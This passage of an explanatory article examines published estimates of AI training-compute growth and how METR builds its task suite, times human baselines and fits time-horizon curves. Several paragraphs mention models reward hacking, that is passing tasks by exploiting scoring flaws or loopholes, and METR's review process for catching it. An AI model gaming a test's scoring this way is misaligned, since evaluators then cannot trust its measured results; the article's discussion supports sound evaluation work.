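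*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had already found a slowdown at the frontier. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. The BIC favoured a kinked line by 32 points, and he counts 5 to 10 as strong evidence. But he used Epoch AI's data, so his result supports Epoch AI's finding less than it seems to. His rule is also more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten list, because a single huge model raises the threshold for everything released after it but takes up only one place in the list.

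Sevilla and colleagues had used a third selection, record-setting models, and found instead that growth was equally fast before and after September 2015. So the case for a slowdown around 2018 is fairly strong, but the growth rates before and after it are uncertain.

Epoch AI found no reliable change of slope for notable models as a whole. The kinked line outperformed the straight one in only 42% of bootstrap samples, and the upper limit for recent growth was more than 100,000x a year. That absurdly high limit points to a weakness in the method. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of the kink, but ten notable models may all come out within a few months, and a line fitted to so short a period can have almost any slope.

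### Published estimates compared

The first widely quoted doubling time came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* in 2018. OpenAI originally gave it as 3.5 months, a figure the research group AI Impacts recorded at the time, and later gave it as 3.4 months. OpenAI based it on well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were reported in enough detail to estimate how much.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
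|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | about 10x | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x (3.8x–5.3x) | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | Sept. 2015–2022 | 2.3x (1.6x–3.0x) | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
| Epoch AI | notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x–4.6x) | 5.9 (5.4–6.4) |
| Epoch AI | top ten at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x–5.7x) | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) |
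| Epoch AI | top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–Sept. 2025 | 4.7x (4.3x–5.2x) | 5.4 (5.0–5.7) |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x (4x–6x) | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) |

Sevilla and colleagues report 95% intervals, and Epoch AI reports 90% intervals. The 4.7x for notable models comes from Epoch AI's results table, but the rate in the same chart's headline is 4.4x.

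The slowest estimate, 9.9 months, is one of the weakest. It is based on 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the apparent slowdown might be noise. They were also not confident that large-scale models formed a separate trend.

The 5x figure is still current. Epoch AI repeated it in an update on 5 November 2026, and its *AI scaling*, which lists its work up to late November, contains no newer fit. But the update may not include much new data on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. If the line starts in January 2020, it ends around September 2025, more than a year before the update.

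### Why the 3.4-month doubling time did not last

OpenAI's estimate depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012. That is 18.2 doublings in just over 60 months, or one every 3.3 months. Ending the calculation with GPT-3 instead lengthens the doubling time to 4.8 months. This result uses GPT-3's release date and an estimate by Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

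AlphaGo Zero's training compute is disputable. Epoch AI's table now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the figure implied by OpenAI's ratio. The lower figure probably leaves out the compute used to simulate the games that AlphaGo Zero trained on. With that figure, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 1,400 times as much training compute as AlexNet, and the doubling time over the same five years would be 5.8 months, close to the later estimates. So when the doubling time is calculated from these two models, the choice of whether to count the simulated games could account for the whole difference between OpenAI's result and the later estimates.

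The fast growth was not entirely due to one system. Epoch AI's frontier rate of 6.9x a year from 2010 to mid-2020 implies a doubling time of 4.3 months even over this longer period. Part of the explanation is that researchers made a one-time shift to using much more of the available computing power. According to OpenAI, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large-scale results over the next two years used 10 to 100. After that, new methods and specialised hardware let developers spread training over many more chips. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments used little of the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing.

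Cost would have ended the trend soon anyway. OpenAI thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. At 10x a year, compute would have grown 100,000-fold in five years, which would have required hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware at 2018 prices. Better chips would have lowered that bill, but not by nearly enough to sustain the trend.

Training compute fell below the trend soon after OpenAI published it. By the estimates of the time, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that a model would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to the trend, which would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

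### How an error in one model changes the rate

Suppose compute grows 5x a year for five years, a total factor of 5^5, or 3,125, and an analyst calculates the growth rate from only the first and last models. If the analyst overestimates the last model's compute threefold, the apparent growth is 9,375-fold, or 6.2x a year. If the analyst underestimates it threefold, the apparent growth is 1,042-fold, or 4.0x a year. In general, an error by a factor e in one endpoint multiplies or divides the estimated yearly growth factor by e^(1/T), where T is the number of years between the models. A threefold error is the limit of Epoch AI's "confident" grade, so even a record with that grade can distort the growth rate this much.

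In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of the largest models put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the table that runs to September 2025 gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute grew 3.1x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 by the first estimate and 3.9x a year by the second.

A regression reduces the problem considerably. With 50 models spread evenly over the five years, a threefold error in the last model's compute figure changes the fitted rate from 5x a year to only 4.9x or 5.1x. The effect is larger with ten models, as in the worked example, where a threefold error in Grok 4's figure would change the fitted rate from 4.8x to 4.3x or 5.4x.

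More models do not help if the errors in recent estimates all go in the same direction. Suppose the analyst has 50 models and underestimates all ten from the final year by a factor of three. The fitted rate falls from 5x to 4.1x, almost as far as in the two-point calculation. Overestimating all ten by the same factor raises it to 6.1x. Such shared errors are plausible because estimates for recent closed models often rely on the same kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores or cost. If every estimate in the dataset were off by the same factor, the fitted rate would not change.

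### Missing models at the end of the line

The regression excludes models without a compute estimate, and these are now concentrated at the end of the period. Epoch AI's table to September 2025 has no entry for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5. Only five of its 2025 models are large enough for the top ten: Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4. None of the models listed after Grok 4 is large enough.

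Gaps in the data can bias the fitted line in either direction. If a developer trains a record-breaking model without disclosing enough to estimate its compute, the line ends too low. Smaller models with published figures may also enter the top ten in its place. But if the missing models are mostly medium-sized, as many of the best models after GPT-4 were, the few very large known runs have too much influence and the line ends too high. In the worked example, the last two records both come from xAI, and removing them lowers the estimated growth from 4.8x to 4.4x a year.

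Gaps in the data can change estimated growth rates. In an analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip speed, number of chips and training time. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, compared with 4.2x for training compute itself. Each trend used a somewhat different set of models because developers had disclosed different details. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year.

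By September 2026, the line in the worked example had reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute of Grok 4. The record had grown only 3.2x a year since GPT-3 if no one had trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, or 4.3x a year if an undisclosed model had kept up with the line. In 2025, the publication Transformer reported the view that the very large runs had only paused, partly because companies needed time to build more data centres.

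The published interval of 4x to 6x does not account for models without compute estimates or for an error shared by the newest models. A bootstrap resamples only models that have estimates, and random changes to individual figures do not represent a shared error. Epoch AI lists the assumption of unbiased compute estimates as a limitation of its trend for notable models. An analyst can at least check how much the fit depends on the newest records by refitting the line without the last year, and by refitting it with all of that year's estimates multiplied or divided by three.

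## Building a task suite and timing people on it

Outsiders can estimate training compute from what developers disclose, but METR has to create its own data to measure time horizons. Before it runs any model, it needs tasks ranging in length from seconds to many hours, each with a scoring rule and the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

### The tasks

TH1, the suite METR used in its 2025 paper, has 170 tasks from three sources:

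| Source | Tasks | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | one-step decisions, single words of code, arithmetic |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | machine learning research |

One SWAA task that Kwa and colleagues describe is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. An HCAST task that takes 56 minutes is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a script that converts data from one format to the other. For one RE-Bench task, METR scrambled the numbers that a language model uses to represent each token, and the person or AI has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

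An HCAST task consists of written instructions, any files needed and a program that computes the score. Similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, form a task family. METR had someone complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Automatic scoring makes it easy to test many models, but it excludes work that only a person can judge.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because models released before 2023 fail almost everything else in the suite. Its staff wrote 71 of them before testing any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. Most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so TH1 has few tasks between 30 seconds and four minutes, and horizon estimates in that range are imprecise.

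For TH1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The new suite has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more.

Horizons measured on the two suites can differ considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Part of the difference is random variation between runs, but METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. An analyst who combines horizons from TH1 and TH1.1 in one trend should therefore check how much the change of suite affects the slope.

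Long tasks remain scarce. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the best models reached in 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated. TH2 has longer tasks and also adds more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

### Timing people

METR calls a timed attempt by a skilled person a human baseline. For TH1 it used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of that time went to 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which averaged about four and a half hours each. People succeeded in 286 of those attempts and in 236 of the 249 attempts at SWAA tasks.

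For HCAST, contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents but could not use AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. This set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement, which is far too much for a two-second task, so METR had its own employees do the SWAA tasks in a web app that starts the clock after the general instructions and stops it when they answer.

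A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times:

length = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed at it. Completion times are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so a few very slow people would dominate an ordinary average. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 16^(1/3), or 2.5 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 3.7 hours. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the ordinary average did.

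For RE-Bench, METR instead gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. It counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and uses the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark. METR let participants use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks in TH1, either because everyone failed or because nobody tried. It estimated their lengths from similar tasks and from test runs under looser conditions. David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, gave a probable example in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The task is to break a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing a short fingerprint of a file, by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint.

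TH1.1 relies much more on estimates than TH1 does. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. Those five may well be the five RE-Bench tasks, since METR paid people for at most about eight hours on a task and few could have recorded a longer success. If so, none of the TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more has a length based on people working until they finished.

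### How noisy the lengths are

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts numbers on the random error in these lengths. The analysis treats each successful time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for every task. In tasks that several people completed, the natural logarithms of the times had a standard deviation of 0.78. Since 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, 80% of single attempts should fall within a factor of

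e^(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7

of the true length, which METR rounds to about 3. For a task with a true length of two hours, that means anything from 45 minutes to nearly five and a half hours. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of successes, so with four of them, 80% of task lengths would be within a factor of about 1.6.

METR measured the error in its estimates using tasks it had estimated before anyone completed a baseline. The standard deviation was 1.05, so 80% of estimates fall within a factor of about 4. This suggests that an estimate is somewhat less accurate than the time from a single successful attempt. The error may be larger for tasks that have only an estimate, because METR could make the comparison only for tasks that somebody had completed.

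The noise also biases the longest time estimates upward, since some tasks rank among the longest only because their estimates came out too high. METR therefore thinks it has overestimated the length of most of the longest tasks, which would tend to inflate the time horizons of the most capable models.

### Discarded failures and pay

These calculations do not detect errors that affect all the successful attempts at a task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that leaving out failures makes tasks look too short. People could drop a task they were not making progress on, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, so the average included only those who finished in time.

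The contributor compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100 hours. If every time in each range is equally likely and people have to stop after 8 hours, METR would give both tasks a length of about 4 hours. The geometric mean of all the times would be almost 5 hours for the first task and 39 hours for the second. The recorded length would not reflect the fact that only 7% of people would finish the second task in time.

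Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that people's success rates on the longer tasks were often below 50%, so the estimated lengths of these tasks may be too low. Their pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, because they could earn more by moving on to a task they were more likely to complete.

METR still had reasons to leave the failures out. Some people failed because they lacked a particular skill, got bored or were interrupted, and such failures reveal little about how hard the task is for an AI. METR would also need more attempts at each task to use failures properly. Rein suggested survival analysis, a method from medical research that could treat an abandoned attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.

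The treatment of failures affects comparisons between models and people. When METR calculated a horizon for its human baseliners as it does for models, counting their failures, it got about 1.5 hours, although it had paid them for up to eight. METR considers this figure artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to give up. Even so, a model with an eight-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a person given eight hours, since METR counts the model's failures and discards the person's.

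The contributor trusted the estimates even less. Nobody had completed a baseline of the contributor's task, so METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester were both paid more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest, but objects to the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

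If baselines understate the length of easier tasks and estimates overstate the length of harder ones, the horizon will appear to grow faster than it does. The contributor tested for this by refitting the trend without the estimated tasks, and the result hardly changed. One possible reason is that the models of the time failed most of those tasks anyway, so it made little difference whether METR listed one at 10 hours or 20. This result is less reassuring for TH1.1, because METR estimated the lengths of most tasks near Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

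In reply to the post, METR researchers said they had spent more than $150,000 on baselines alone and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The contributor had also refitted the trend using only HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private, to rule out models having seen the tasks in training. This left 32 of the 170 tasks, which by METR's estimate widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. It also removed every task that models older than GPT-4 could do, which left a third of the original time span and made the error in the slope another three times larger. After METR pointed out the missing SWAA tasks, the contributor put them back and got a result much closer to METR's.

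### Who the timed people are

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Kwa and colleagues think the contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. A more typical group would take longer on the same tasks, which would give every model a longer horizon.

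METR tries to choose people who would do such tasks at work. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that this hides differences in difficulty. Someone who knows calculus may solve a simple differential equation about as quickly as most people multiply two two-digit numbers, so both tasks would be given about the same length. Rein replied that METR wants to leave out the effect of expertise. Models already answer questions that few people can, yet fail at long jobs that need no rare knowledge. He hopes human time captures something closer to the number of steps in a task.

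METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take in a familiar job, because the contractors are new to each project. Its staff watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all 50 recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they needed to be reminded of, such as how to set up a network connection.

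### Contractors and maintainers

METR used real work from one of its own code repositories to measure how familiarity with the code affects the time a task takes. It collected five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) and split one in two. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve them and gave some of the same issues to contractors. Maintainers then scored the results as they would a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before adding it to the code. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

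| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16x | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5x | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14x | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6x | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and half of their solutions still had flaws. They often had to learn the repository's tools and methods before they could start. The contractor who worked on issue 9-2 did a slightly different version of it.

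METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Because o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, its failure would be surprising if the task's length were five minutes, but much less so if it were the 93 minutes the contractor took. The models' results on the other issues also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

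The ratio is very rough because it rests on only four comparisons from one repository. It does not justify dividing published horizons by 5 or 18 to convert them into maintainers' time. METR designed its suite to need little background knowledge, so the gap between newcomers and maintainers is probably smaller there. The experiment supports METR's description of the horizon as a measure of work for someone new to the project. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace an hour of its own engineers' time would need to time those engineers.

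### Running the models

To attempt a task, a model needs a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. For TH1, METR ran most models in a simple scaffold that lets them use Python and the Bash command line. The model issues one command, reads the output and continues until it submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 performed poorly in this scaffold, so METR used one that has the model propose six commands at each step, score each one twice and run the best. GPT-2 could not process enough text at once to use a scaffold, so METR assumed it would score zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, which is reasonable because GPT-3 scored zero on them.

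METR adjusts the scaffold on a separate set of development tasks to avoid tailoring it to the test tasks. The effort varies by model. For TH1, its engineers spent two to three weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for other models. Some models may therefore have been capable of more than their horizons indicate.

The software used to run the evaluations can also affect the result. With TH1.1, METR moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates on the two platforms, and both did better in Vivaria. METR attributes little of the overall change between TH1 and TH1.1 to the move.

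A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR made about eight attempts per task for TH1, and the figure in its current guide is six. It also limits the number of tokens a model can use. In late 2025, Rein gave the limit as about 8 million, which is enough for a long task and costs no more than about a tenth as much as hiring an expert. In the tests for the 2025 paper, most models stopped improving well before they reached the limit, so a higher one would probably have helped them little. METR repeats this check after running new models.

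METR then marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. On HCAST tasks with partial scores, the model has to reach the same target that METR set for people, and on RE-Bench it has to match the average human score. With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be nearly two hours, about twice the pass-or-fail figure. Kwa and colleagues think partial credit overstates recent models' horizons, because getting an average score of one half is easier than matching people half the time.

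A model can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR looks for signs of this in the runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

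## Fitting a 50% time horizon to one model's results

After scoring a model's attempts, METR fits a curve relating the model's pass rate on each task to the time the task takes people.

### The logistic curve

METR uses a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the model's chance of success on a task
- t is the task's length in human time
- h is the model's 50% time horizon
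- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off with length
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1

METR knows the task length t in advance and estimates the horizon h and the slope β from the model's results. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so the predicted probability of success is σ(0), or 50%, for any slope. This makes h the 50% time horizon.

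The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope β of 0.8 has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks. Doubling the length to four hours divides its odds by 1.74, which lowers its chance to 36%.

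The 80% horizon follows from the same formula. At 80% success the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4, so

(h / t)^β = 4

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, the exponent is 1.25 and 4^1.25 is 5.66, so the 80% horizon is 120/5.66, or about 21 minutes. For any success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Solving for β gives the slope from a pair of published horizons. In the original paper, the four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies slopes between 1.0 and about 0.77.

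These formulas assume natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, which Nguyen and Fithian use, the same curve has a slope of 0.55 instead of 0.8. Using 0.55 in the formula above would give an 80% horizon of 10 minutes instead of 21.

The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, because it comes from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can get shorter when the model improves at tasks it rarely solves. The extra successes on hard tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on easy tasks.

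### Finding the best values

METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Its program maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the share of attempts the model passed, p is the chance of success the curve gives for a task of that length, and w is the task's weight.

The fit can be calculated by hand if a suite has tasks of only two lengths. Suppose a model passes 90% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 30% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. The curve has two unknowns, so the best fit goes exactly through both pass rates. The odds of passing are 9 at 15 minutes and 3/7 at 240 minutes, so they fall by a factor of 21 while length rises by a factor of 16. The slope is log 21 / log 16, or 1.10, and the horizon is 15 × 9^(1/1.10), or 111 minutes, although no task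 in the suite has that length. The real suite has many lengths, and no logistic curve can match every pass rate, so the fitted curve only approximates them.

METR sets the weight w to one over the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family. The tasks in TH1.1 belong to 79 families, the largest with about 20 tasks. Tasks in a family resemble each other, so 16 of them provide more evidence than one task but less than 16 unrelated tasks. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task that is alone in its family. The square root is a rule of thumb. METR found in March 2026 that removing the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

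Extra attempts at a task do not give it more weight, because S is a share. This is sensible because repeated attempts mostly have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model leaves the older horizons unchanged. The fit also does not use release dates, so it does not build in the exponential trend.

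### The difference from item response theory

The method resembles item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed to score people and test questions together. A common form is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is a person's ability, b is a question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. All three are unknown at the start. The analyst estimates them from the answers, so a question counts as hard if even strong candidates tend to get it wrong.

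Kwa and colleagues instead set a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. This puts a model's ability on a scale of minutes and lets METR score one model without data on any other. However, the curve treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard, although some are much harder for models than others. METR also fits a separate slope for each model, whereas the IRT formula above has a separate slope for each question.

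How well human time substitutes for learned difficulty depends on the tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits an IRT model to results on METR's tasks and compares the learned difficulties with the logarithm of human time. A straight line explains 81% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. The relationship is much weaker in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which covers 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of only 0.42 between times predicted from learned difficulty and the real times. The two results may not conflict, because METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours and a strong relationship is easier to find over such a wide range. But anyone calculating horizons on another benchmark should check the relationship there first.

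### The regularization error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not maximise the likelihood alone. It maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

Subtracting β² is a form of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Here it pulled the slope towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. METR later said it had no good reason to regularize the slope.

The penalty's effect on a horizon depended on how strong the model was. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the curve could still move sideways to match the model's average pass rate. In effect, the curve tilted around a point in the middle of the results. If a strong model's results hold the curve at 80% on one-hour tasks, lowering the slope from 0.8 to 0.75 lengthens its horizon from 5.7 hours to 6.3, or by 12%. If a weak model's results hold the curve at 20% on one-hour tasks, the same change shortens its horizon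 from 10.6 minutes to 9.4.

When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, although their 80% horizons changed more. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% fall equals about a month of progress. Figures published before the correction, including the 214 minutes METR gave for GPT-5 in January 2026, contain the error and are not comparable with later ones.

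In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that regularization made little difference to the trend, but the models they checked had horizons under two hours, well short of the longest tasks. An analyst can repeat the check for each new model by refitting with a much weaker penalty. METR's code still contains the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

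### How very short tasks affect long horizons

A logistic curve can also be too shallow without any penalty, because a few failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the fit. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the model passes only 90% of its attempts. The average log-likelihood is then

0.9 × log 0.999 + 0.1 × log 0.001 = −0.69

A prediction of 50% would score the same. The program can improve the score by making the curve shallower, which lowers the predictions for short tasks. But the curve has only one slope parameter, so this also raises the predictions for long tasks, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours whose results could keep those predictions low.

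METR measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, and the implied slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The 50% horizon did not fall substantially for any other model METR tested, probably because Claude Opus 4.6 was the closest to the limit of what the suite can measure.

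In the original paper, pass rates also dropped abruptly between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks, which a smooth curve cannot reproduce. But leaving out the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, so they are not the only source of the distortion.

### Alternatives to the logistic curve

METR tried eleven alternative fitting methods. One gives all models the same slope. Another multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so the predicted chance of success never exceeds 99.5%, and a variant also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. Several others replace the logistic function or minimise squared errors, which reduces the effect of a single surprising failure on the fit. The most flexible methods assume no formula and estimate the curve directly from the pass rates, for example with a rolling average.

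For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR published enough about four of the fits to compare them for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncorrected horizons in this table are worked back from the percentage changes it reported:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon corrected for noise in task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
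| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, multiplied by 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours |

For the last column, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. The four curves then agree much better, but the correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. In a simpler test, treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by a smaller amount, 10% to 15%.

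To see which curve predicts best, METR removed one task family at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the model's results on the missing family. It removed whole families because a curve could otherwise do well by being fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. The Weibull curve, most of the other logistic versions and one of the flexible methods performed about equally well.

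The choice of slope therefore affects the estimated horizon. The curve that predicts best gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% shorter than the official one. If models share a slope, however, adding a new model can slightly change the horizons of all the older ones.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) reports a better result for a flexible method, an isotonic fit that assumes only that success never rises with task length. Across 18 models, the isotonic fit had a cross-validated squared error of 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic curve with separate slopes. On log-loss, which measures likelihood, it was only 2% better. If tasks from one family were in both the training and test sets, the test would have favoured the more flexible curve. The analysis is also unreviewed, so METR's comparison is the stronger evidence.

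Flexible curves also have a practical problem. An isotonic curve falls in steps, so a small change in the data can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%. To reduce this sensitivity, Gulyas uses the median curve from many resampled datasets. When METR added noise to the task lengths, one of its flexible fits sometimes never fell to 50%, so the model had no horizon.

### A constant rate of failure

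Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a reason behind it. He supposes that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time, and cannot recover from a failure. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If a model's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, its 50% horizon is a half-life. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work then has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The curve needs no separate slope parameter, and the 80% horizon is always log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

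For a 50% horizon of two hours, the two curves compare as follows:

| | Logistic, β = 0.8 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 21 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 23 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 36% | 25% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 25% | 6% |

The two curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 4.5. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

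Ord drew his curve over the original paper's charts and judged that it fitted about as well overall, better for some models and worse for others, but he did not test this formally. He prefers his curve because it has one parameter instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) likewise describes the extra slope parameter as a drawback that comes with the logistic curve's flexibility.

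METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit Ord's curve poorly. The Weibull curve has the form

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

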